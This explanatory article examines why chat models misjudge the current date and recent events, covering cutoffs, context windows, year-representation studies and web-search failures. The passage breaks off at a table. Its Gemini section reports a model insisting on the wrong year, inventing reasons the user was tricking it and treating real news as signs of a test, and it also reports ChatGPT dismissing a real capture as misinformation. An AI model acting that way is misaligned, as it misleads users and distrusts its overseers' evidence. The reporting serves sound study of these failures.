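# Why language models lose track of the present in long conversations

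## What can a chat model know about the present moment?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Chat models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are language models that their developers have trained further to hold a conversation. People use them for tasks that take hours or weeks, such as planning a trip or running a project. In that time the date changes, a restaurant may close, or the user may change their mind about something they wrote earlier. Chat models often fail to account for these changes. They give advice that fits last year, or build a plan on an arrangement that the user dropped twenty messages ago, and they write these answers as fluently as correct ones.

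A chat model sometimes loses track of the present because nobody gave it the new fact, and sometimes its reply is wrong even though the fact is in the conversation. Telling these cases apart requires some idea of what information the model has when it writes.

### Fixed weights and a growing text

According to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, everything Claude knows about the world comes from either its training or its current context. The same is true of other chat models.

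Training produces a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns the text it reads into the text it writes. Developers first train the model to predict an enormous body of text, and the weights come to hold a good deal of factual knowledge as a side effect. Developers then train the model further, in a stage called post-training, to make it an assistant. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. A user's corrections during a conversation don't change them, so the next user starts from the same model.

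A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives that model's cutoff as 30 April 2026. Anthropic gives the end of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1, in instructions dated 1 September. That model's built-in knowledge was therefore two months old when the instructions came out, and it keeps getting older while people use the model.

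*In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper about continuing to train models after release, identifies the main drawback as lost certification rather than computing time. A released model gathers benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) describes work by Jiajun Fan and colleagues on a model that adjusts its own weights, where the hard part is finding which of 27 billion to change. They tested whether the model could repair a "broken" version, which is quite different from learning a new fact, such as that a meeting has moved.

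For anything recent, an ordinary chat model depends on its context window, which is the text it can read when it writes a reply, including instructions, the conversation so far and whatever other software has added. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens this to a working memory. GPT-6 Astra's window holds 1,050,000 tokens (fragments of text about four characters long), and Anthropic puts a million tokens at roughly three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software can have the model summarise everything so far and replace the original with the summary. Anthropic calls this compaction and warns that it may drop details.

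Each message in a conversation, from the user or the model, is a turn. The model doesn't retain earlier turns between requests. OpenAI describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". When a user sends a fifth message, the software also sends the model the first four and its own four replies, and the model computes its next reply from the full conversation.

A chat model receives old and new statements together, as text of the same kind. If a user writes "dinner at seven" and later "half past eight", the model receives both times, and the earlier one is not automatically removed or marked as outdated.

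The model's private working is a partial exception to the rule that everything comes back. Some models write a reasoning trace before the final answer, and in the Claude 4 models that Anthropic describes, the software strips traces from earlier turns out of the window. Anything the model worked out there but left out of its reply is then gone. (OpenAI lets developers keep the reasoning across requests with its GPT-6 models.)

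And between turns nothing happens at all. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, call this the Standby State: the model waits for input and performs no computation. The Active State runs from the arrival of a message to the end of the reply. They relate clock time to text with a simple equation,

$$T_{wall} = T_{tok} \times V,$$

where $T_{tok}$ is the number of tokens and $V$ the number of seconds each one takes. While the model is writing, $V$ is fairly steady, so the length of its own output could serve as a rough clock. On the user's side $V$ could be almost anything. Someone may think for ten minutes over five words, or paste in ten pages in a second, and the bare text looks the same either way. It also looks the same if the user shut the laptop and came back on Thursday. A model can run at a set hour without a message from the user, but only if some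 other program, such as a scheduler, starts it.

### How the present gets in

News of the present can reach a model by several routes, all of which end in the context window.

- The system prompt is a block of instructions and facts that the operator (the company running the service) places before the conversation. It often contains today's date.
- Users report things themselves: "I've just landed", or a photo of a departures board. With GPT-6, a user can also send a correction while the model is still working, a feature that OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* calls mid-turn steering.
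- Timestamps, if the software attaches them to messages, show when each one was sent and so how long the silences were.
- A tool call is a request by the model to outside software, such as a clock, a calendar or a booking system. The model only writes the request. As OpenAI points out to developers, it is their application that executes it and returns the result.
- Web search is a tool call too. The model, or software around it, turns the user's question into queries and reads what comes back, which may itself be old: OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* warns that results can be "incomplete, outdated, or incorrect". Someone or something also has to decide to search. Anthropic writes that Claude makes that decision on every turn, and makes it in favour of searching more often when the user has chosen a higher effort setting.
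- Memory systems store notes from past conversations and put them into later ones. Many depend on retrieval, which means selecting the stored text that seems relevant to the question at hand. A note records how things stood when the model wrote it, which may have been months ago.
- Audio and video can carry the present more directly. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) announced in November that Claude can join a Google Meet call as a visible participant and answer questions during it.

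Developers can refresh live context (information about the present supplied while the model is running) as often as they like. For example, Anthropic gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an updated count of the tokens left in its context window after each tool call. Anthropic compares a model without that count to a contestant on a cooking show without a clock.

### What operators supply about date and place

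Most products give the model little information about the present moment. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026) is several thousand words long, but only a few lines near the end deal with the present. There Anthropic gives the model's knowledge cutoff and instructs it to answer as "a highly informed individual in Jun 2026" would if talking to someone from a later date. The software fills in the current date and time at a placeholder. Anthropic also instructs the model to point users to web search wherever its knowledge may be out of date, and not to confirm or deny claims it cannot check about events after the cutoff. The prompt does not include the user's location.

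The programmer Simon Willison, who tracks these prompts, noticed that the date placeholder occurs only once. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), he attributes its late position to caching, which lets software reuse its processing of the unchanging text before it. He also found that the published text is incomplete. When he questioned the model, it described further blocks on memory, past chats and web search that the software adds depending on which features are on. Anthropic's *System prompts* confirms part of this. The company publishes only one of several versions, which it uses in some chats with web search off. The software also determines whether the date stays right in a chat that runs past midnight, since it can update the date with each request or keep the first one.

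Operators sometimes fill a specific gap in a model's knowledge by adding information to its system prompt. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. This happened after the training data for Claude Opus 5 ended, so Anthropic added a notice about it to that model's system prompt, with the remark that Claude "knows about them only from this notice" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A model learns about any recent event in the same way, from text it is given after training.

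OpenAI supplies the current date where developers can't see it. Willison (2025) reports in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* that he asked GPT-5 for the date through the developers' interface, without including it in his request, and got the right answer. OpenAI's later *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to stop supplying the date because the model already has it in UTC, the world's reference time. But at eight in the evening on 5 December in New York, the UTC date is already 6 December, so a model with only that date could look up the wrong day's opening hours for "tonight". OpenAI leaves it to developers to add the user's local date where it matters.

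Google's *Prompt design strategies* advises developers using Gemini 3 Flash to supply the current time, add the sentence "Remember it is 2026 this year", and state the model's knowledge cutoff, January 2025. The reminder would be unnecessary if supplying the date were enough, so the model may still default to a year learned in training even when the prompt includes the date.

Chat services handle location differently. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai passes users' questions to other companies' models along with the date, the time zone and the preferred units of measurement, and can add the user's city. ChatGPT may estimate a general location from the user's IP address, though OpenAI notes that a VPN, which routes traffic through another place, can make the estimate inaccurate. Users can also share their device's location with ChatGPT, but this is off by default.

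### Situational awareness

Researchers who study pilots and other operators of complex systems use the term "situational awareness" for keeping up with a changing situation. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley gave the standard definition in a 1995 paper, which IEEE's *Situational Awareness* summarises as three levels: perceiving the elements of the environment, understanding what they mean, and projecting how they are likely to develop. For example, a pilot reads the fuel gauge, understands that the reading is low for this stage of the flight, and foresees that the plane can't reach the planned airport. A pilot who does well at one level can still fail at the next.

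Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* treats attention and working memory as critical limits on how well operators maintain situation awareness. The comparison with a chat model is loose, because a model's context can hold text three times as long as *Moby-Dick*, far more than a pilot can keep in mind. But an instrument reading helps a pilot only once the pilot takes it in, and a model may likewise fail to use information that is in its context.

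AI-safety researchers also use the phrase "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, for instance that it is a language model or that someone may be testing it. A model could have much of this knowledge and still not register that the user's train left an hour ago.

In Endsley's account, action comes after awareness. With a chat model the reply is usually all that anyone sees, and a user gets nothing from an understanding that never reaches it, so for a model it makes sense to count acting on the facts as part of situational awareness. Fitted to a conversation, her levels then become four steps:

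1. obtain the current fact;
2. recognise that it replaces an older one;
3. work out what follows from it;
4. let that govern the reply.

### A dinner booking

Suppose that on Monday a user, Ana, asks a chat model to help plan her Friday evening. She has a 7:00 reservation at a restaurant half an hour away, so they settle on a taxi at 6:30 and a babysitter from 6:15. On Wednesday, after a long stretch of the same chat about other things, she writes that the restaurant could only fit them in at 8:30. On Friday morning she asks the model to write a text confirming the babysitter's arrival time, which should now be 7:45.

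If the restaurant had emailed Ana about the change and she hadn't mentioned it, the new time would not be in the context window, and the natural answer would be 6:15 unless the model asked her or checked her inbox through a tool. Making the original booking through the assistant wouldn't have helped much. ChatGPT can find a table, but OpenAI states that it does not save, modify, cancel or display existing reservations, and the confirmation goes to the user by email.

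Once Ana has mentioned the change, the context window contains both times. She never wrote "forget seven o'clock", and 7:00 appears more often because it is in her first message, the plan and several of the model's replies. The model can go on treating 7:00 as current, or conclude that Ana has two dinners. A memory system can make this worse if it retrieves Monday's note without Wednesday's.

A model that has moved the dinner to 8:30 may still have the taxi at 6:30. Nobody has stated a new time for the taxi or the babysitter, so the model has to work out both from the half-hour journey and the fifteen-minute overlap in the old plan. The babysitter will also be staying later and may have a last bus to catch, which Ana hasn't asked about.

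The model may also do all of this correctly in its reasoning trace and then write "See you at 6:15!" because it copied the time from the earlier plan. This error can be harder to spot when the model uses tools. For example, its reply to Ana may give the correct time, 7:45, while the calendar entry it creates is set for 6:15.

If the text message gives 6:15, the babysitter arrives an hour and a half early, and nobody can tell from the message alone which step went wrong. Asking the model when dinner is would narrow it down. If it answers 7:00, it either never received the change or didn't treat the new time as replacing the old one. If it answers 8:30, the error came later. The remedy depends on which step failed, since access to Ana's email would have helped if the model had never received the change, but not if it already had both times.

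## What year does a model think it is?

A model that leans towards a year from its training, even with today's date in the prompt, must store that year somehow. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford looked for it in open models, whose weights anyone can inspect, and found two representations of the year (*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, 2026). One shows in the model's choice of verb tense, and the other in its answer when asked the year. The two usually agree, but they stop agreeing when someone tries to change them.

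### The year in the grammar and the year in the answer

Give a language model the words "In 1960 there" and it will almost certainly continue with "was" or "were". After "In 2040 there" it will favour "will". Somewhere between those years the balance tips, and van Adrichem and colleagues call the tipping point the associative current year. It is the first year $y$ for which

$$P_y(\text{was}) + P_y(\text{were}) < P_y(\text{is}) + P_y(\text{are}) + P_y(\text{will}),$$

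where $P_y$ is the probability the model gives to each word after "In $y$ there". Those five words take up over 90% of the probability on average, so little is lost by ignoring the rest.

With some invented numbers:

| Year in the prompt | was + were | is + are + will |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 2023 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 2024 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 2025 | 0.15 | 0.77 |

This model is still slightly more likely to use the past tense than not for 2023, but less likely for 2024, so we can infer that its associative year is 2024 without asking it for the date.

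The declarative current year is the year the model states. The researchers measured it by averaging the years the model gave in response to ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?" and "Write a story, starting with the current year".

The tense test was run on 13 base models, which have had initial training on text but no post-training. The associative year differed by an average of 0.85 years, or about ten months, from the date on which the training data ended. An earlier method, which looks for the month whose version of Wikipedia the model predicts best, missed by an average of 2.71 years on the same models. The tense test's errors were nearly always early, with the present placed before the cutoff for eight of the 13 models and after it for one.

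Factual knowledge was a much worse guide. The team asked versions of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the latest Summer Olympics or the latest Nobel laureate in physics. The base versions gave the answer that was correct at their cutoff for only 4% of prompts, and one that had been correct earlier for 81%. So a model can use verb tenses that fit 2023 while giving an answer about the Olympics that is several years older.

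OLMo 2 also shows where the two years come from, because its training data is public. Its initial training has two stages, and the associative year of the version with one billion parameters (weights) moved from 2021 to 2023 when the second stage introduced a smaller set of texts. The researchers then counted how often each tense follows "In [year] there" in samples of the two sets. The tipping point in the counts also moved, from 2020 to 2024. The associative year therefore looks like a statistic of the training text.

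Before post-training, the same small model gave years that averaged 2011 and varied by about 15 years from prompt to prompt. After the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns from example conversations, it gave 2023 on all ten prompts, the most common year in those examples. When the team removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more and repeated the training, the model gave 2021 on every prompt. Learning to follow instructions seems to make the model give one consistent year, and the years in the examples influence which one.

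### Trying to move both years at once

Operators write today's date into a system prompt so that the model will treat it as the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with the line "The current year is" followed by each year from 1900 to 2250. They used a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on conversations with such a line. The model stated the requested year in 94.6% of the 351 cases, but its verb tenses shifted to match that year in 1.7%, or six cases. Without this fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

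They also tried two ways of altering the weights. First, they shifted all the years in the post-training examples by a fixed amount, such as 18 years forward, and trained eight models on the shifted examples. Second, they used weight editing, which computes a small change to selected weights so that the model gives a different answer to a particular kind of prompt. Each cell below gives the resulting stated year, followed by the associative year.

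| Target | System prompt | Training on shifted years | Edit aimed at the stated year | Edit aimed at the associative year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
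| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Interventions aimed at the stated year move it to whichever year they target. Only the edit designed for the associative year moves that one, and it leaves the stated year at 2022 or 2023. Training on shifted years is a partial exception. It moved the tenses most of the way to 2041 and 2058 but could not move them to before 2020.

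This pattern suggests that the model computes the two years separately, and the team looked inside the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to check. They fed it a sentence about one year and, partway through the computation, replaced a single component of its internal activity with the same component from a sentence about another year. Across a long run of layers, the tense followed the transplanted year. Swapping a random component did not have this effect. To study the stated year, they switched off parts of the model a few layers at a time, and the parts that mattered changed with the wording of the question. Often the most influential position was the first one in the prompt, regardless of the word there. Failing to find a common mechanism for four phrasings in one model is weaker evidence than finding one would be. The editing results make the separation more convincing, because each edit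 changed the year it targeted and had little effect on the other.

The 1.7% needs careful interpretation, though, because the test counts only exact matches over 351 years. Most of those are years like 1900 or 2250, which nobody needs a chat model to treat as the present. A real service needs to correct the model's date by only a year or two. For 2029, six years after the model's default of 2023, the system prompt did move the tenses to exactly the right place.

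Other models also gave less consistent results than OLMo 2. The team repeated the prompting test on nine models from two more families, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with up to 27 billion parameters. The largest Qwen model always stated the prompted year, and its tenses matched that year in 53.3% of cases, the highest rate of all. A Qwen model a third of its size also always stated the prompted year, but its tenses matched in only 1.1% of cases. In one small Gemma model, the tenses matched the prompted year more often (39.9%) than the stated year did (23.1%), so the stated year isn't always easier to change.

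Asking a model for the date is a poor way for an operator to check whether the model is using that date in the rest of its writing. But the study doesn't show that the leftover year does any harm, because it did not test advice, plans or any other task a user might bring. A preference for "is" over "was" after "In 2024 there" may never affect a restaurant recommendation. The models tested are also much smaller than the ones behind the leading chat services.

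Larger models show a roughly similar gap between what they say about time and the knowledge they use. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a method financial researchers use to test a model's forecasting on past events, in which they tell it to answer as if it were an earlier date. With that instruction, the share of answers in which OpenAI's GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. The instruction changed how GPT-5 described its answers but left the knowledge behind them in place. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to know the outcome more often, also with no real change in accuracy. These results don't confirm the Stanford result, because pretending to forget is a different task from allowing for events one has never heard of.

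A date in the prompt can change a model's answers even when it is irrelevant to the question. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) gave six open models prompts that differed only in the date, using plausible dates from 2024 to 2026. On tests of subjects such as school mathematics and programming, a median of 6.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong.

### Gemini's doubts about the date

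Some models have even argued with users who told them the correct year. In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it that the year was 2025. According to Storyboard18, the model insisted that it was still 2024, the last year its initial training data covered. Karpathy wrote on X that when he tried to prove the date, the model "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it".

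Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model had no internet connection at first. Once it could look things up, it accepted the date and apologised. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes it as writing, "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now."

All of these reports trace back to one man's posts, but other users ran into the same problem, and it wasn't always resolved as cleanly. The February 2026 blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes a case where Gemini 3 Pro, with search switched on, was asked who leads the US Department of War. The model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning trace it described the news items it had found as "alternate reality or satire". On another question, it took the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as a further sign that someone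 was testing it. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, written within days of the model's release, reports that the model treated a nonfiction newsletter as fiction, partly because the system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025.

More evidence doesn't necessarily help. Once a model assumes it is being tested, it can treat a current date and fresh news stories as part of the test, since a good test would include them. According to the February post, Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end, so the confusion usually just wasted time and computation. But it can also mislead users. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future :-)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user showed the model a log with a 2026 date, and the model took the date for a bug in the log. Anyone who believed it would have tried to correct a clock that was already accurate.

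In *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?*, Google DeepMind later measured the habit and traced part of its origin. Researchers gave models 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026 and counted how often a model doubted, in its reasoning or its reply, that the year was 2026. They then took Gemini 3 Flash as it was before post-training and trained it on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3, using answers from different sources. The doubt appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when the answers were the ones supplied with the OLMo prompts or were written by two Chinese models. Since the prompts were the same each time, the doubt came largely from the answers.

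In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the answers mentioned a date. Dropping these prompts had almost no effect on the behaviour, but replacing Gemini's answers to them with OLMo's removed it. The researchers think the doubt fits so well with everything else in Gemini's answers that the model picks it up from the remaining ones.

Google DeepMind could switch Gemini's doubts on or off by changing only what came after the initial training. The associative year comes from the initial training, so an associative year stuck in 2024 doesn't seem to explain the doubts. The problem may not be unique to Gemini. A reader who posted a quick test under Google DeepMind's article found disbelief in Google's open Gemma models, though not much more than in Qwen.

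Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, have had a different kind of trouble with dates. Android Authority (2025) found them giving the wrong current year in May 2025, and Google corrected the error within days. The following January, Futurism found one that had the current year right but got the subtraction wrong, denying that 2027 was next year because it was "two years away from the current year (2026)".

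### Working out that time has passed

Without a date in its context, a model can still make a sensible guess at the year. The present can't be earlier than the model's cutoff and is probably well after it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, four months after its stated cutoff. If people use such a model evenly over the year after its release, the average question reaches it ten months after the cutoff. For a cutoff in March or later, the best single guess is therefore the next calendar year. The same arithmetic applies to newer models. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) lists a cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8 and of 16 February for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

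A model's guess at the current year starts out wrong if it misjudges its own training cutoff, and many models do. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares each developer's stated cutoff with the one the model gives when asked. Claude Sonnet 4 answered April 2024, nine months too early. Claude 3 Opus answered 2021, though its training data ran to August 2023. One likely reason is that people keep writing about any given month for years, so a model has read relatively little about the last few months before its cutoff. A model's knowledge can also end well before its official cutoff. Qian and colleagues tested models on dated financial facts. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which has a stated cutoff of December 2023, did no better than chance on facts from after mid-2021, yet it claimed to know the answers for facts up to early 2023. GPT-5's knowledge and its claims to knowledge both ended in the third quarter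 of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff.

Evidence on whether the 2026 models make the inference is thin. In *What year is it today?*, the software company Opper asked several models that could read one another's replies. GPT-5.5 answered 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 "most likely 2025" and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2024. Opus objected that two of the others were relying on their training cutoffs instead of the actual date, but kept its own wrong answer. GPT-5.5's correct answer is weak evidence, since OpenAI gives that model the date in a way developers can't see. In a similar exchange with slightly older models, DeepSeek V3.2 answered "I don't know", which was true. These are single runs on a company's web page, and a proper test would have to make sure that no date reached the models.

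Language models don't seem to use the present as a natural reference point. In late 2025, *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* reported that versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini answered "Yes" to the question in its title when asked for a single word. They also answered yes when asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December. The one-word limit kept them from asking which December was meant, but a person would have assumed the most recent one.

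## Does web search keep a model's answers current?

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. A few hours later, *Wired* asked the free versions of four chatbots why the United States had invaded the country and captured its leader. Gemini answered correctly. Claude had no record of the event at first, then searched the web and corrected itself. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and attributed the user's confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation. Perplexity, a service built around web search, answered that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes both denials.

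*Wired* described the wrong answers as "expected behavior", because the model behind ChatGPT had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disputed this in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff can't explain both answers. The Tow Center blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. It calls the failure to search on a plain news question a product defect, since companies advertise live search as the fix for old training data.

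The second test doesn't show why the first went wrong. By 5 January there was far more coverage to find, and OpenAI may have fixed the problem. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports that ChatGPT already had the story right a couple of hours after *Wired* asked, and he assumed that OpenAI had patched it. A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power to answer it. Perplexity's answer, which mentioned "late 2025", could also have come from a search that returned only old pages.

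ChatGPT had made the same kind of mistake in July 2024. According to Futurism, it called reports of an assassination attempt misinformation five hours after a gunman shot at Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania.

To give a current answer, a chatbot has to identify that the question depends on recent events, run a search, and find an up-to-date page. It then has to use the page's information instead of what it learned in training, and keep using the new fact for the rest of the conversation.

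### Deciding to search

A service could avoid the first mistake by searching every time, but searches take time and computing. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) defines over-searching as searching past the point where the extra time and computing are out of proportion to the gain in correct answers. That point depends on the use, and a medical question can justify much more searching than a casual chat. Most services let the model, or software that routes each question, decide whether to search, and CJR notes that companies don't disclose how the routing works.

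In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested how well commercial models decide whether to search. Half of the 400 multiple-choice questions were about facts from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training data ended. One asked which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. The other half were common knowledge. Every question included the option "not enough information", and each model could choose whether to use its maker's search tool. The table shows the share of questions for which each model searched. A time cue is a year, or a word such as "recent" or "latest".

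| Model | Common knowledge | Recent news, with a time cue | Recent news, no time cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 34% | 2% |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched almost every time the question contained a cue, but didn't search for about a fifth of the recent questions without one. The question about Maduro, as Slashdot reports it, also had no cue. It was a past-tense question about why something had happened, like one someone might ask about the 1989 invasion of Panama.

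Mistral Small was right in 38 of the 39 cases where it searched. On the other 152 recent questions, it chose "not enough information" 90 times without searching, though a search would probably have given it the answer. The comparison with GPT-5 mini is a little unfair to Mistral Small, because the researchers instructed the models to search only for current information or obscure facts, and an error in their code kept that instruction from reaching GPT-5 mini. Other software faults made it impossible to judge how the Gemini and Claude models in the study used search.

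A model that readily guesses might also search less, because it can give the user an answer without searching. When the researchers ran the same questions with the search tool switched off, Mistral Small still answered 57% of the recent questions, GPT-5 mini 50% and Grok 4 Fast 30%. Roughly seven or eight in ten of those answers were right, probably because the wording and the options gave clues. But GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched about equally often when they could, so in this small comparison a model's readiness to guess didn't predict whether it would search.

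### How well search works on the day's news

When a chatbot searches the web, it can now answer most questions about that day's news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Each day they used a model to write 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC News stories in six languages, then asked all six chatbots the questions with web search on. Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and both Gemini 3 models got more than 90% right, with Gemini 3 Flash the best at 95.6%. GPT-5 got 85.0%, and the older and smaller GPT-4o mini got 69.0%.

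The team also ran the English questions with search off. Accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, and the models got only 51% to 61% right, on questions where blind guessing would give 20%. Search therefore supplied about half of the models' advantage over blind guessing, and the rest came from what they already knew or could infer. (Grok 4 went from less than one error a day to about twelve.)

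These were favourable conditions. The questions included the date, which made it obvious that they were about the present, and the BBC's stories are easy to find through other outlets even where the BBC blocks AI companies from reading its site. The five answer options also helped, as accuracy dropped from 87% to about 71% when the team removed them for one day's questions. Every model did worse in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. The chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet when answering Hindi questions.

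An earlier study reported much worse results, though it counted faults of many kinds, not just outdated information. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 organisations assess answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, as Popular Information describes. Of more than 2,700 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem, according to Above the Law (2025). The most common, in 31% of answers, was a missing or misleading source, which even an up-to-date answer can have. Another category, major accuracy problems, affected 20% of answers and includes outdated information as well as other errors and inventions. Gemini had the worst overall figure, 76%, mainly because 72% of its answers had sourcing faults, as Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports.

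Live search has also made chatbots more willing to answer, which can mean giving a false answer where they would once have declined. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots on false claims circulating online. In August 2024, the chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions. A year later, with access to the live web, they declined none, and the share of answers repeating a falsehood had risen to 35%, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Some of the pages they found came from networks that Russian disinformation operations had set up for this purpose.

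The chatbots seem to have improved at this since then. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a later test by the US broadcaster NPR and two NewsGuard researchers. They wrote 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran or Russia had pushed, all of which first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. One was the claim that Ukraine, not Russia, had damaged a historic Ukrainian monastery in June. The popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The questions were different from those in NewsGuard's 2025 test, so the two results don't give a rate of progress. But the events were recent, and most of the chatbots had evidently found out what happened and weighed the conflicting reports sensibly.

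### Old pages and wrong pages

*Web search in Latin America* (2026) explains that language models have no web index of their own, so they often rely on the ranked pages that search engines return. A page can rank highly because it matches the topic, even if it is two years old or about a slightly different matter.

This stage caused most of the errors in the BBC test. In 39% of the 1,497 wrong answers, the search found nothing useful. In another 33%, the chatbot found a page on the right topic that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article gave the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, English-language maritime sources gave 10% to 12%, and models answered with the English figure. When a model did find the right page, it almost always took the right answer from it. Suzgun and colleagues classed only 1.8% of errors as confusion about time, but they think more such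 errors were counted among the answers from the wrong page, for instance where a model mistook an article's date for the date of the event.

Same-day news may be one of the easier cases, because many outlets cover it at once. A change in a price or tax rate gets much less coverage, and the old figure remains on thousands of pages. Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* describes a July 2026 test of 15 assistants, in German and English, on 44 facts that had recently changed and six that hadn't. Of the 1,320 answers about changed facts, 242 (18%) were outdated or wrong. No assistant invented a change to any of the six stable facts. Mistral's assistant gave the 2026 price of Germany's national rail pass as €49, the 2024 price, instead of €63. ChatGPT gave the current tax rate on restaurant meals when asked in German and the old one when asked in English.

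The test comes from a search-marketing site, and its author calls the counts "directional, not lab-grade", but the differences between products are large. Claude made no errors in 100 answers, ChatGPT made 8, Gemini 16 and Copilot 52. According to the author, the best results came from assistants that searched on every question. Copilot made the most errors even though it visibly searched too, so the quality of the search must also matter.

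A model that does well on one kind of changing fact may still do badly on another. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on real voters' questions for a nonprofit. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that, overall, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude, which had a perfect score in July, gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, and ChatGPT did so one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic dispute parts of the findings. Election rules differ from place to place as well as from year to year, so a model can find a current page and still give the deadline for the wrong district.

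Sometimes the page a model finds is wrong. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots produce over 3,000 guides, for addresses in every US county. Many of the errors came from websites that appeared to be partly AI-generated. In one guide, ChatGPT included a Missouri Senate race that wasn't taking place that year. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models kept repeating false claims after it had written about them. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some chatbots presented outdated information as current or missed a change in policy.

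To find where search fails, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SealQA*, wrote 254 questions for which a search engine returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. They revised each question until several models failed on it, and sorted the questions by how often the answer changes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from two of the models they tested.

| Model | Search | Answer never changes | Changes over several years | Changes within a year |
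|---|---|---|---|---|
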